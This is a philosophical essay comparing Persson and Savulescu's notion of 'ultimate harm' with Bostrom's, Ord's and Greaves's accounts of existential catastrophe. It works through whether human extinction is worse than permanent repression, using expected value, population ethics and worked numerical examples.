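# Ultimate harm, existential catastrophe, and whether extinction is worse than lasting repression

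## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

Moral philosophers have two names for the worst that could happen to humanity. In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (2011), Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu use "ultimate harm" to mean making worthwhile life on this planet forever impossible. The term "existential catastrophe" developed from Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) and covers any event that destroys humanity's long-term potential, whether or not anyone survives it. Both definitions raise, but do not settle, the question of whether it would be worse for humanity to die out or to live on under a regime that nobody can ever remove.

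Three futures make the question concrete. In the first, everyone dies this century. In the second, comfortable stagnation, people live pleasantly for many millions of years but never develop much beyond where they are now. In the third, lasting repression, humanity survives just as long, but under a world government that denies most people basic freedoms and that no one can overthrow.

Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, counts human extinction as one kind of existential catastrophe. Two others are "permanent stagnation", in which humanity survives but never comes near the limits of feasible technology, and "flawed realization", in which it gets the technology but makes dismal, irreversible use of it. A repressive world government could fall under either of these two, depending on whether it froze technology or exploited it.

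Putting these futures in one class does not rank them. Suppose the future humanity can reasonably hope for is worth 100, and any permanent loss of 80 or more counts as catastrophic. Then the class includes futures worth 15, 0, and minus 50, where a future worth minus 50 is one in which most people would have been better off never existing. If we knew only that all three were in the class, we could not rank them. Bostrom calls the other classes of existential catastrophe comparable in seriousness to extinction, but that is a claim about rough size. He also denies that existential catastrophes are bad by definition, and allows that one could even be beneficial if it prevented a worse one.

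The gap matters in practice. Bostrom's rule of thumb, "maxipok", is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. Under this rule, a government that could lower the risk of extinction only by raising the risk of permanent dictatorship would minimise the sum of the two risks. That is sensible if the two outcomes are about equally bad, but otherwise it could be a serious mistake.

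### Parfit's comparison

Much of the case for treating extinction as special goes back to a thought experiment in Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Each is worse than the one before. He supposed that most people would see the greater difference between peace and the 99 percent war, but he thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater.

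Parfit disagrees with the majority because of what could come after the war. The deaths alone seem to support the majority, since with eight billion people alive, the 99 percent war kills 7.92 billion and the 100 percent war only 80 million more. But the Earth will remain inhabitable for at least another billion years, and civilization began only a few thousand years ago. If that whole possible history were a day, the first five thousand years would take up about four tenths of a second. The survivors of the 99 percent war could still have the rest of that history, and the 100 percent war would prevent it.

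Bostrom estimates that if a billion people can live sustainably on Earth for a billion years, there is room for at least 10<sup>16</sup> lives of normal length. That is more than a million times the number of people killed in the 99 percent war. Rendall cites an estimate of the same order, on which the 100 percent war is "something like a million times worse".

This reasoning depends on the survivors recovering. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, describes a nuclear war that leaves a much smaller population living at subsistence level, with advanced civilization never rebuilt. If Parfit's 99 percent war led to that outcome, the difference in badness between it and the war that kills everyone would be much smaller. The reasoning also depends on the later lives being worth living. A billion years of history under an immovable tyranny would be just as long, but it is far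 from obvious that losing it would be the same kind of loss.

Parfit expected two very different groups to share his view. Classical utilitarians, who judge outcomes by the sum of happiness, would regret the happiness that extinction prevents. Parfit cites the Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick, who thought the destruction of mankind would be the greatest conceivable crime. The other group sees little value in a mere sum of happiness and cares instead about "ideal goods": the sciences, the arts, and moral progress towards a wholly just world community. The highest achievements of these kinds probably lie in future centuries, so this group would also consider extinction a disaster.

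The two groups agree about extinction but need not agree about the other futures. Comfortable stagnation would leave plenty of happiness but end further achievement, so a believer in ideal goods might think it not much better than extinction. A utilitarian's verdict depends on what humanity would otherwise have become. Bostrom's 10<sup>16</sup> lives on Earth amount to about 10<sup>18</sup> years of human life, whereas his lower bound for biological humans spread through the accessible universe is 10<sup>34</sup> years. Even a billion contented years on one planet would be a tiny fraction of that. Lasting repression by its nature rules out the just world community, but how much happiness it would leave is an open question.

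### Welfare, probability and population

Welfare is how well a life goes for the person who lives it. A life is worth living if it contains more good than bad for that person, and the neutral level is the point where the two balance. A clerk in a dictatorship who gets 30 units of good from family, food and work, and 20 units of bad from fear and censorship, has a life worth living. A prisoner in the same country's labour camps, with 5 units of good and 60 of bad, is far below the neutral level. Persson and Savulescu argue that killing harms people to the extent that their lives are worth living. Where life is worse than non-existence, they think death can be a benefit, and so euthanasia can be too. They assume that human life is normally above the neutral level. That assumption needs an argument under lasting repression, because a regime that takes away everyone's freedom may or may not leave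 most people above that level. Philosophers also disagree about how much freedom itself adds to a life.

The expected value of an event is the average value of the futures that might follow it, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a free future is worth 100, a permanently repressed one 10, and extinction 0. A coup installs a world dictatorship that has an 80 percent chance of lasting forever and a 20 percent chance of falling soon, after which humanity recovers completely. The expected value after the coup is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 100, or 28. If a free future had been certain beforehand, the coup lowered the expected value by 72, although the actual future will be worth either 10 or 100.

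Multiplying this way gives great weight to small changes in probability when the stakes are large. Bostrom considers reducing existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point, or 10<sup>−8</sup>. Multiplied by 10<sup>16</sup> lives, that reduction is worth a hundred million lives in expectation. Readers who distrust this result may distrust the method rather than the figures. Greaves uses expected value because it is the orthodox measure, and invites anyone with a different decision theory to substitute their own.

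Greaves also distinguishes judging an event ex post, by what actually follows from it, from judging it ex ante, by the probabilities at the time. Suppose you help somebody across the road. This small disturbance changes which people are later born, and a century later, through events nobody could have foreseen, a permanent totalitarian takeover follows. Ex post, your help caused humanity to lose most of its future. Ex ante, it was harmless, since staying on the pavement was just as likely to end in disaster. The first test of an atomic bomb is the reverse case. Some people at the time feared the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. That turned out to be physically impossible, but Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk, because a decision has to rest on what the people making it know.

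This distinction matters much more for repression than for extinction. Once everyone is dead, there is little doubt about how long that will last (unless a new intelligent species evolves), whereas the permanence of a regime is always a forecast. Bostrom's 2002 paper classes a Nazi-style Reich that lasts ten years as an "endurable" disaster, extremely horrible but something from which humanity could eventually recover. If the same Reich never ended, it would be "terminal". People living in its fifth year could not know which kind they were in. Greaves describes a similar case, a global takeover made possible by AI. An observer soon afterwards would naturally call it an existential catastrophe, but on a purely ex post definition that label stays provisional for as long as the dictatorship might still fall.

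These futures differ in who exists and how many people there are, so comparing them also requires a population axiology, which is a theory of which outcomes are better when they differ in that way. The simplest is the total view, on which an outcome is as good as the sum of the welfare in it. On this view, a world of a trillion people at a welfare level of 1, whose lives are barely worth living, is better than a world of ten billion people at a level of 80, because its total welfare is 1,000 billion rather than 800 billion. *Parfit's Puzzle* (Kitcher 2000) sets out the problem with a starting population that is also ten billion. Parfit named the result the "Repugnant Conclusion" and looked for a theory that avoids it without absurdities of its own, but by the end of *Reasons and Persons* he admitted that he had not found one.

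If a trillion people live under an immovable regime at a level of 1, the same sum puts their future far above extinction on the total view, and even above a free world of ten billion flourishing people. If each person's level were two units lower, at minus 1, the regime would be worse than extinction by as much as it was better before. That change might be hard to detect in any single life, but it reverses the ranking. Rival axiologies may give less weight to creating new people or more to preventing suffering, and they do not all produce these rankings.

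### Two literatures and their purposes

The literature on existential catastrophe has the longer history. In *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, Beard and Torres (2024) trace secular thinking about human extinction from nineteenth-century fiction such as Mary Shelley's *The Last Man* (1826) to the scientists who warned about nuclear weapons after 1945. The academic field dates only from the early 2000s, and they divide it into overlapping waves. The first grew out of transhumanism, the project of using technology to go beyond human biological limits. Bostrom's 2002 paper shows the connection, since much of the potential it discusses is the potential to become "posthuman". After 2009 the effective altruism movement brought money and attention, along with longtermism, the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority. More recent work studies global systems and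 focuses less on ethics.

Humanity has learned to manage earthquakes, epidemics and wars by suffering them and adjusting afterwards, but that method is useless against a disaster that allows no second attempt. Bostrom therefore wanted a term that covered every irrecoverable outcome, including some with survivors. By 2013 he was using the same category to argue that, if so much is at stake, reducing these risks should be the dominant consideration whenever people act out of impersonal concern for humankind.

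Persson and Savulescu came to their term through the ethics of human enhancement. In 2008 they argued that science was putting weapons of mass destruction within reach of small groups, that a large population is bound to include a few people willing to use them, and that better education alone would probably not remove the danger. They proposed "moral bioenhancement", which uses genetic or other biological means to strengthen altruism and the sense of justice. Harris (2010), in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, attacked the proposal and called their pessimism about cognitive enhancement close to paranoia. They replied in their 2011 paper and made their case at book length in *Unfit for the Future* (Savulescu and Persson 2012).

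In that reply, Persson and Savulescu use ultimate harm as the extreme case of their claim that harming is easier than benefiting. Any driver could kill several people today by steering into a crowd, but hardly any driver will get the chance to save as many. A superpower could end all worthwhile life with its nuclear weapons, but nobody could guarantee that worthwhile life goes on forever. For this argument they needed a harm large enough to justify drastic prevention, so they had no particular need to distinguish between the ways in which humanity might survive badly.

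Persson and Savulescu (2024) came closer to that subject in *On the prospects of longtermism*, a reply to the philosopher William MacAskill, who is optimistic about the long run partly because people rarely do evil for its own sake. They agree about motives but argue that terrible futures can come about by mistake, or as side effects of people favouring themselves and those close to them. They think some of these futures would be so bad that a painless end to all human life beforehand would be better. They had in mind devastation, weak recovery and new wars over scarce resources, not dictatorship, but they already rank one kind of survival below extinction.

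## Ultimate harm: the end of worthwhile life on Earth

Persson and Savulescu made their argument before they adopted the term "ultimate harm". In the five claims that sum up their 2008 paper, which Harris quotes in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, they write only of "great harm". They end that paper with the "Deplorable Word" from C. S. Lewis's children's stories, a curse that kills everyone in the world except the speaker. By 2011 they were using "ultimate harm" to mean making worthwhile life on this planet forever impossible. The wording in *Unfit for the Future*, which *Moral bioenhancement is dangerous* (2015) quotes, is almost identical.

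In *The Duty to be Morally Enhanced*, Persson and Savulescu (2017) repeat the definition and call the event's negative value "indefinitely high" because it would prevent an indefinitely large number of worthwhile lives. That need not mean infinite, since in 2011 they had written that worthwhile life might otherwise have continued for millennia, a long but finite time.

### What the definition takes in

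Persson and Savulescu explain "worthwhile" as "at least better than non-existence". This sets the bar at the neutral level, although "at least" leaves room for a higher one. Suppose the survivors of a nuclear war each have 11 units of good in their life and 10 of bad. If the bar is the neutral level, their lives are worthwhile and the war was not ultimate harm. If a worthwhile life also needs some freedom or achievement, the war may have been ultimate harm. The lower bar fits Persson and Savulescu's argument better, since they measure the harm of killing by how far a life is worth living for the person who has it. But they do not commit to a theory of what makes a life go well. In 2017 they wrote that pleasure and pain are certainly part of it, but doubted that these are the whole. The definition alone therefore leaves open whether losing one's freedom could push a life below the bar.

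The definition also requires that no worthwhile life at all be possible. If a world dictatorship kept nine billion people in misery while ten million officials and family members lived well, it would not meet the definition, because those ten million would have worthwhile lives. The same is true of any regime whose rulers enjoy their position, even if it lasts forever.

"Life" could mean human life or all sentient life, which includes every creature that can feel. Persson and Savulescu argue that altruism should extend to all sentient beings, and their 2011 example of ultimate harm is a superpower exterminating all sentient life with nuclear weapons. Some of their other examples fit the human reading better. For instance, scientists in Australia accidentally made a strain of mousepox that killed nearly all infected mice, and Persson and Savulescu fear that terrorists could modify smallpox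 in the same way, raising its death rate from 30 percent to almost 100. But smallpox infects only humans, so if it killed all of us, animals such as elephants and dogs would survive, and some of their lives would presumably be worth living. Human extinction by smallpox would therefore not be ultimate harm on the sentient reading.

The words "on this planet" made little practical difference in 2011, since nobody lived permanently anywhere else. They would matter if a million people lived contentedly in a self-sufficient colony on Mars. The end of worthwhile life on Earth would still be ultimate harm, even though humanity would have survived.

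"Forever" has to mean the rest of the time in which the Earth could have supported worthwhile life, because the planet will not stay habitable forever. "Impossible" rules out cases in which worthwhile life could return. If a war killed every animal but left microbes, creatures that can feel might evolve again within a few hundred million years, and worthwhile life would only have been interrupted. It would also only have been interrupted if people lived in misery but their descendants could still recover. Nobody can establish ultimate harm from the state of the world afterwards alone, since the definition also concerns what could happen later.

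The definition does not mention death, so it covers any event that makes worthwhile life impossible, whether by killing everyone or by leaving people alive in conditions too bad for any life to be worth living. *The Choice Between Moral Enhancement and Ultimate Harm* (Rakić, 2013) includes both possibilities explicitly, defining ultimate harm as harm that permanently destroys sentient life on Earth or makes its conditions so unbearable that life is no longer worth living.

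Rakić attributes this idea to Persson and Savulescu, but changes it in two ways. In one formulation, it is enough that life "in general" will not be worth living, which allows exceptions, so the dictatorship with ten million contented officials could count. Rakić also writes of degrees of ultimate harm, and of forms "milder" than self-annihilation. Impossibility has no degrees, so these make sense only as degrees of badness, and "milder" is then misleading because survival in misery can be worse than extinction. Suppose the worthwhile lives that the Earth would otherwise have held are worth 100 in total. Extinction replaces them with 0, while survival in misery might replace them with minus 50, because lives below the neutral level are worse than no lives. By "milder", Rakić may mean only that fewer people die.

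The word "harm" raises a further difficulty. Persson and Savulescu say that to harm somebody is to make them worse off than they would have been without the act. A bomb that kills eight billion people harms all of them. But people who are never born are not made worse off, because they never exist, and the loss of their lives is supposed to be the main reason ultimate harm is so enormous. The term therefore relies on the broader idea that an outcome is worse if it contains fewer good lives. Someone who rejects that idea can still regard ultimate harm as a catastrophe, but would judge its size mostly by what happens to people who exist.

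### Why harming is easier than benefiting

The argument about harming and benefiting is partly about opportunity. A driver who could kill several people by steering into a crowd could save as many only if that many were in mortal danger and he was in a position to help. Persson and Savulescu consider an obvious counterexample. By their figures, most people in affluent countries could save about 1,350 lives over a lifetime by giving to effective aid agencies, far more than a driver could kill. They reply that this depends on unusual global inequality and on agencies that other people have built. For a fair comparison, they say, we should imagine equally efficient "harm agencies" that sell cheap ways of killing.

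That reply is not very satisfying because it replaces the actual world with an imaginary one. In the actual world, a well-off person would probably find it easier to save a thousand lives than to take a thousand. But the argument has a better part that does not depend on drivers or donors.

A living body needs oxygen, water, a beating heart, the right temperature and many other things, and removing any one of them kills it. Persson and Savulescu compare a person's life to a house of cards, which falls when someone removes a single card. In their 2017 paper, they connect this fragility with entropy, the tendency of ordered systems to become disordered. There are many more ways to damage a system that works well than to improve it, so random interference will usually do damage.

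Persson and Savulescu also argue that a killer does more harm than a rescuer does good, even when both acts are equally easy. If a woman has forty good years ahead of her, drowning her is enough to deprive her of all of them, but pulling her out of a river is not enough to give them to her, because she will also need food, medicine and luck in avoiding fatal accidents. They conclude that the rescuer cannot take credit for all forty years.

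This conclusion is hard to reconcile with their own account, on which an act benefits somebody if it makes that person better off than they would have been without it. The rescue gives the woman forty more years when she would otherwise have had none, so by that measure it benefits her exactly as much as drowning would harm her. The rescue gives her those years only if other things also go well, but the same condition applies to the forty years a killer would take from her.

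The argument assumes that life is worth living. Persson and Savulescu accept that when a life is not worth living, the comparison reverses, and killing does more good than saving would do harm. In their 2024 paper, they accept the same for a whole hellish world. So their claim that ultimate harm has no equally great counterpart holds only if the future is worth having.

The house-of-cards argument also applies to repression, though they do not discuss this. A permanent dictatorship is a complicated system that needs loyal police, reliable supplies, and an orderly way to replace leaders who die. By the same reasoning, it should be easier to disrupt than to maintain. But no one has to organise misery from neglect, since people without food or shelter become miserable anyway. The argument therefore gives us more reason to fear extinction or lasting deprivation than lasting tyranny, unless someone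 can explain what would keep the tyranny stable.

### Harris's objections and the replies

In 2008 Persson and Savulescu pointed to the 2007 shooting at Virginia Tech, where one man killed 32 people within minutes, and said that it is almost never possible to save 32 lives in that time. Harris called this claim "manifestly absurd". In December 2009 Jasper Schuringa, a passenger on a flight to Detroit, overpowered a man who was trying to set off a bomb, and probably saved all 290 people on board. Persson and Savulescu do not deny that such rescues happen, but they claim that they are rare and that a rescuer has to wait for a threat, while a killer can create one.

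Vaccines are a harder case for them. Harris argues that a permanent preventive measure saves lives every year. Eradicating smallpox will probably save at least as many lives as the disease had taken. Protecting people can also be quick, since giving 32 children polio vaccine on sugar lumps takes little longer than the shooting did.

Persson and Savulescu reply that the World Health Organization needed ten years, from 1967 to 1977, to eradicate smallpox, and had to reach every country. Terrorists who released a modified virus in every major airport could kill as many people much faster. Spreading a disease also takes less knowledge than preventing it. English colonists spread smallpox by handing out infected blankets, whereas protection required someone to invent a vaccine. Defenders also have to block every method of attack, because even if everyone were safe from smallpox, a killer could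 turn to ebola or a nuclear weapon.

This does not fully answer the point about permanence, since ten years of work may protect people for centuries. But the smallpox case suggests that such benefits are less permanent than the harms they prevent. Persson and Savulescu note that Russia and the United States still have stocks of the virus. The benefit of eradication will last only as long as nobody releases it, whereas the deaths smallpox caused are permanent.

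Harris also argues that if someone mad or bad is about to set off a doomsday machine, a good consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, can save the world just as quickly by killing him first. Persson and Savulescu agree, but deny that this would do as much good as the bomber would do harm. The bomber would make worthwhile life impossible forever, whereas killing him would not guarantee that it continues, because another bomber might try tomorrow or an asteroid might hit. They answer Harris's own remark that there is no such thing as ensuring safety by saying that death can be ensured.

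I think this reply shows that ultimate harm is permanent in a way that no rescue can be, but not that the harm is larger than the benefit of preventing it. Suppose that, apart from this bomber, worthwhile life has a 10 percent chance of ending in any given century. It then has about ten centuries left on average. The bomber would destroy those ten expected centuries and the person who stops him would save them, so the harm and the benefit are equal in expected value. They differ in permanence because a dead planet stays dead without any further action, while a rescued one needs people to keep preventing catastrophe century after century.

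Permanence matters more as more people gain the power to end worthwhile life. If a thousand people had that power, and each independently had a one in a thousand chance of using it in any given year, the chance that none of them would use it that year would be 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or about 37 percent. If moral enhancement made each of them ten times less likely to use it, the chance would rise to about 90 percent, but the chance of getting through ten such years would again be only about 37 percent. This supports the worry that a few dangerous people are enough to cause ultimate harm, and Rakić's point that the probability of annihilation will never be zero, however much people improve.

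### Small risks and slow disasters

One dispute is over how much a small chance of ultimate harm should count against large and likely benefits. Persson and Savulescu argued in 2008 that faster scientific progress could be a bad bargain even if its expected benefits exceeded its expected harms, because human survival was at stake. They compared it to a lottery with a 1 percent chance of losing everything and a 2 percent chance of winning a little, and said that it would be almost crazy to play. Fenton (2010), in *The perils of failing to enhance*, objects to this way of setting up the bargain.

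Expected value is enough to reject that lottery, without a special theory of catastrophe. If everything you have is worth 100 and the prize is worth 1, your expected loss from playing is 1 and your expected gain is 0.02. The prize would have to be worth 50 for the gamble to break even. Fenton objects that the benefits of science are nothing like a small prize. They may be small for people who already live very well, but a great many people live with disease, disability or failed harvests, and they could gain enormously.

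In *The turn for ultimate harm*, Persson and Savulescu (2011) reply that their argument relies on giving special weight to even very slight risks of major catastrophe, and they defend doing so. Ultimate harm then counts for more than it would in an ordinary calculation of expected harm. But the extra weight favours slower science only if slower science carries no such risk, and Fenton argues that it carries one too. She thinks that without cleverer scientists and economists, humanity may fail to deal with climate change, and that this failure could destroy humanity. If faster science adds one percentage point to the risk of ultimate harm through weapons, and slower science adds one through climate change, weighting both risks more heavily leaves them equal. Persson and Savulescu deny wanting to pause cognitive enhancement, since it may be needed to find means of moral enhancement in time.

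It is less clear that environmental damage could be ultimate harm in the strict sense. According to *Moral bioenhancement is dangerous*, the climate crisis is the cause of ultimate harm that features most in the book's case for moral bioenhancement. *The epidemiology of moral bioenhancement* lists more causes, including antibiotic resistance and injustice spread by misinformation. These could be disasters, but people had lives worth living before there were antibiotics. Even a much hotter Earth could probably support a few worthwhile lives, and that would be enough for the harm not to be ultimate. Persson and Savulescu (2017) describe a more plausible route, in which environmental damage leads to a war over dwindling resources and the weapons used in it end civilization.

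Coyne (2018), in *An Unfit Future*, argues that the ecological crisis is more complex than Persson and Savulescu suppose. Making and shipping the things people buy pollutes other places, their rubbish goes to a distant landfill, and the effects of their emissions come later. A shopper rarely sees the damage, and no single purchase makes worthwhile life impossible, whereas a driver who steers into a crowd knows what he is doing and his act is enough to kill. If only a single act could cause ultimate harm, billions of shoppers could bring it about without any of them having caused it, a problem that Rakić's phrase "series of events" avoids.

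Persson and Savulescu do recognise harm of this kind. They compare it to a lawn that many people ruin by each walking across it now and then, without anyone feeling responsible. They hope that stronger altruism and a stronger sense of justice would help. Coyne doubts that changing people's motives is the right place to start. Coyne thinks even the likelihood of nuclear war depends on the military systems that surround the weapons as well as on the people who control them.

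## Existential catastrophe as the loss of humanity's potential

If even one ruling family lived contentedly, there would be no ultimate harm, but there could still be an existential catastrophe, because survivors of such a catastrophe can live quite well. The simplest definition of existential catastrophe equates it with human extinction, but most writers use a more complicated definition because the simple one has faults.

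### Why extinction is not enough

Greaves amends the simple definition in three ways. First, only premature extinction should count, since humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will run out of usable energy. Second, the end of the human species need not be a loss if our successors have the two properties that she thinks make humans special, intelligence and a high capacity for well-being. These successors might be descendants who had evolved enough for biologists to class them as a new species, genetically enhanced people, or AI systems. Third, it does not matter where they live. If people lived just as well on other planets, the Earth could become uninhabitable without an existential catastrophe. Her amended definition is the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life.

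Even this wording has awkward cases. If AI systems that feel nothing replaced us, sentient intelligent life would end. But Greaves points out that those systems might create large numbers of happy beings of some other kind, in which case the outcome need not be a catastrophe. Her underlying concern is whether the long future contains many beings who live well.

More seriously, the amended definition still leaves out disasters with survivors. *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) describes a totalitarian regime that takes over the Earth and uses mass surveillance to prevent any rebellion. Thousands of years later a supervolcano erupts, the ash stops agriculture for decades, and everyone dies. If only extinction counts, the catastrophe is the eruption. Cotton-Barratt and Ord think the takeover had already done most of the damage, because from then on it was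 only a matter of time before humanity went extinct.

They also say the eruption was clearly bad. It was bad for the people who starved, but if most lives under the regime were below the neutral level and would have stayed there, it also prevented a future with more bad than good.

Extreme climate change could also cause a huge loss without extinction. Greaves imagines that it permanently reduces the number of people the Earth can support, without making extinction come sooner. If the Earth could have supported ten billion people at a time but can now support only a hundred million, 99 percent of future lives are lost.

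Her other reason for wanting a broader concept is that people disagree about whether early extinction would be bad. Some think humans do so much harm to other animals that the world would be better without us. Someone who believes this may still regard a permanent totalitarian takeover as a catastrophe, but a definition limited to extinction would exclude it.

### Bostrom's definitions

In 2002 Bostrom defined an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He reached this definition by sorting risks according to how many people they threaten and how badly. Existential risks threaten all of humankind and are "terminal", his most severe category, meaning that they either kill their victims or cripple them irreversibly. His smaller-scale examples of terminal outcomes are death,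 permanent severe brain injury and a lifetime prison sentence for one person, and genocide and permanent enslavement for a whole people.

From the beginning, this literature put permanent loss of freedom in the same category as extinction. But many prisoners serving life sentences would rather be alive than dead, and humanity might reasonably prefer lasting repression to extinction.

By "cripple", Bostrom means radically reducing people's potential "to live the sort of life they aspire to". Taken literally, this is a poor test for a dictatorship, because a regime that controls what people want could leave them living the lives they aspire to. Bostrom himself cites Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* as a case of a stable world government that permanently stops humanity from developing, yet most of the characters in that novel are content. The aspirations of people living under a regime therefore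 cannot be the only measure of what humanity has lost.

Critics have also asked whether the definition is too narrow. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, argues that it should include genocide. People who commit genocide try to change the human condition permanently by removing some ways of being human from the Earth, which seems to be a permanent constraint on humanity's potential. Bostrom, by contrast, treats genocide as terminal only for the people attacked.

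This disagreement depends on whether humanity's potential is a single quantity. If it is, humanity could lose an entire people and still achieve nearly everything it otherwise could have, so the loss would be permanent but not drastic. If each way of being human has irreplaceable value, every genocide permanently destroys part of humanity's potential. Even then, it would be hard to show that any past genocide destroyed most of it. A genocidal regime that ruled the whole world forever would be a much clearer case of such a loss.

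Bostrom's 2013 paper revised the definition. An existential risk now had to threaten either the "premature" extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth, or the "permanent and drastic destruction" of that life's potential to develop in "desirable" ways. This remains the standard definition, and *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), a review of research on extinction, uses it. The word "premature" excludes extinction at the eventual end of the universe. The word "desirable" makes it explicit that identifying an existential catastrophe requires some view about which futures are good.

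The 2013 paper also sorts existential catastrophes into four classes, using "technological maturity" as the dividing line. Humanity is technologically mature when its productivity and its control over nature are close to the highest feasible levels.

In human extinction, humanity dies out before reaching maturity, perhaps because somebody releases an engineered virus. In permanent stagnation, humanity survives but never reaches maturity. This could happen if a war destroyed industry after people had used up the most easily mined coal and metals, so that the survivors could never rebuild. In flawed realization, humanity reaches maturity in a dismal and irreversible form. For example, machines without consciousness could replace people, leaving a rich and capable civilization with nobody to enjoy it. In subsequent ruination, humanity reaches maturity with good prospects but later loses them.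 In the 2002 paper's example, hostile aliens with better technology conquer a civilization that has spread between galaxies. Bostrom thinks we can safely leave that problem to future generations.

These classes sort futures by technology, which makes them a poor guide to repression. A world dictatorship could fall under permanent stagnation or flawed realization, depending on what it did with technology, and a dictatorship that overthrew a free and mature civilization would fall under subsequent ruination. People under these three regimes might live very similar lives, while a gentle theocracy would be in the same class as a cruel one if both banned new technology.

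The classes also do not separate lives worth living from lives that are not, although Bostrom considered the question in 2002 when he discussed voluntary extinction. He wrote that if it really were better not to exist, humanity's collective suicide should not count as an existential disaster, and that it would be one only if it were a mistake. His category of sudden extinctions therefore assumes that being alive is not worse than being dead.

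The same reasoning seems to apply after a takeover. If a regime has permanently closed off every future except miserable ones, humanity has no potential for desirable development left for a later extinction to destroy. On this view, the takeover would be an existential catastrophe, but the extinction would not.

### Ord's definition and how much must go

In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) shortens the definition to "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". His version does not need to mention extinction separately, because extinction is the most obvious way to destroy all of that potential.

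Ord focuses on humans because they are the only beings that we know of that respond to moral reasons, but if we create new kinds of moral agents, "humanity" should include them too. Humanity's potential also includes what humans can do for others. A civilization in which people flourished while keeping trillions of animals in misery might have lost a great deal of its potential, depending on how much animal suffering matters.

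The case of an intelligent species that evolved from raccoons twenty million years after we died out is less clear. On a literal reading of Bostrom's wording, this species would count as Earth-originating intelligent life, which would therefore have been absent only for a while. Ord's wording suggests the opposite, since humanity would not have given rise to the species. Greaves would accept a competitor species as a successor if it had the right properties, although she has in mind one that replaces us directly.

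Ord leaves the size of the loss vague on purpose. He includes cases where some minor kinds of flourishing or a remote chance of recovery remain, but says that the greater part of our potential must be gone and very little must remain. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, an explainer from the research organisation Convergence Analysis, proposes adding "the vast majority" to the definition. It classes smaller permanent losses as "non-existential trajectory changes", which it says can still be important.

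Suppose a free future is worth 100 and a permanent but fairly mild dictatorship is worth 40. Under the dictatorship, the greater part of humanity's potential is gone, but the remaining 40 is not "very little", so whether this is an existential catastrophe depends on which of Ord's two phrases is used. Convergence Analysis would not count it as one, though it could still be the worst thing that had ever happened.

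The proportion lost also depends on how good the future could have been. Ord argues that if our potential greatly exceeds the current state of civilization, locking in the current state would be an existential catastrophe. Suppose a billion more years of life as it is now would be worth 10 units. If humanity could otherwise have achieved 1,000, locking in the current state would destroy 99 percent of its potential. If it could only have achieved 15, the loss would be a third. Only the first case would be an existential catastrophe, even though people would live the same lives in both.

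Ord admits that it may seem strange to call such a world a catastrophe. He compares it to parents' decision not to educate their child. The child does not suffer right away, but the decision may do terrible damage to the rest of its life. The comparison shows that people can lose something very important without noticing. But it gives much less support to the idea that comfortable stagnation is about as bad as extinction, since nearly everyone would think it far worse for the child to die.

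An existential catastrophe also may not look like one when it happens. For slow processes such as climate change, Ord dates the catastrophe to the point of no return, which may come long before the worst effects. Similarly, a dictator might seize power in a violent coup that people could still reverse, then thirty years later acquire a surveillance system that makes the regime impossible to remove. The existential catastrophe would then be the arrival of the surveillance system, which most people might never have heard of.

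Akova (2026), in *Not all extinctions are equal*, argues that the definition of existential catastrophe depends on how an extinction comes about. The essay compares extinction scenarios on several factors, including how much suffering they involve, whether people consent, and whether anyone could reverse them. These differences can affect how bad an extinction is. If everyone freely chose not to have children, humanity could die out with far less suffering than in a war. But both extinctions would end humanity's potential, so both would be existential catastrophes by Ord's definition. Reversibility does bear on the definition, because an extinction that can be reversed does not permanently destroy that potential.

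### Three readings of potential

Ord deliberately does not specify how the set of possible futures determines humanity's potential, though he sketches a couple of options in a footnote. Greaves considers three ways to define potential: the value of the best future still possible, the expected value of the future, and the expected value of the future assuming humanity acts as well as it can.

She tests them with a case she calls "Dictatorship with narrow escape hatch". A totalitarian regime takes over the world, and its structure and technology make it very likely to last until humanity dies out, but people have about a 1 percent chance of overthrowing it. Suppose again that a free future is worth 100, a permanently repressed one 10, and extinction 0. Suppose also that a free future was certain before the takeover, and that a successful revolt would restore it completely.

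| Reading of potential | Before | After the takeover | After extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best future still possible | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Expected value | 100 | 10.9 | 0 |
| Expected value if humanity acts as well as it can | 100 | close to 100 | 0 |

Greaves rejects the reading of potential as the best future still possible, because it implies that humanity would lose no potential in the takeover. People might still overthrow the regime and go on to achieve all 100, even though humanity is 99 percent likely to live under tyranny until the end. The reading does have some appeal. Greaves gives the example of someone who skips a party and so never meets the soulmate who was there. A future with that person may now be closed forever, so potential in this sense can fall but never rise.

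She also doubts that any future becomes strictly impossible. Even after extinction, a quantum fluctuation could in principle put every atom of humanity back where it was. If that possibility counts, even extinction doesn't destroy humanity's potential, and the 0 in the first row of the table should be 100.

We could reply by counting only realistic possibilities, but then we have to decide how probable a future must be to count. With a cut-off of half a percent, the takeover leaves humanity's potential intact, and with a cut-off of 2 percent it destroys nearly all of it. Any cut-off also makes tiny changes in probability far too important. If the line is at 2 percent, a regime that reduces the chance of a successful revolt from 2.1 to 1.9 percent would count as destroying most of humanity's potential, while one that reduces it from 90 to 3 percent would count as doing no damage.

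The word "permanent" in Bostrom's definition causes a related problem, which Cotton-Barratt and Ord illustrate with a regime that humanity has only a slight chance of escaping. The takeover seems to count as an existential catastrophe, because we should try to prevent it for the same reasons we should prevent other existential catastrophes. But if people later escape and recover, the loss was not permanent, so the takeover doesn't fit the definition. Cotton-Barratt and Ord conclude that potential comes in degrees, and that the regime curtails it without eliminating it.

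Expected value allows for this. After the takeover it is 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 100, or 10.9, so humanity has lost 89.1 of its original 100. More generally, Greaves argues that an event can be an existential catastrophe because it makes much worse futures far more likely, even if it rules nothing out. She concludes that "potential", properly understood, is just expected value, and that using the latter term would be less confusing.

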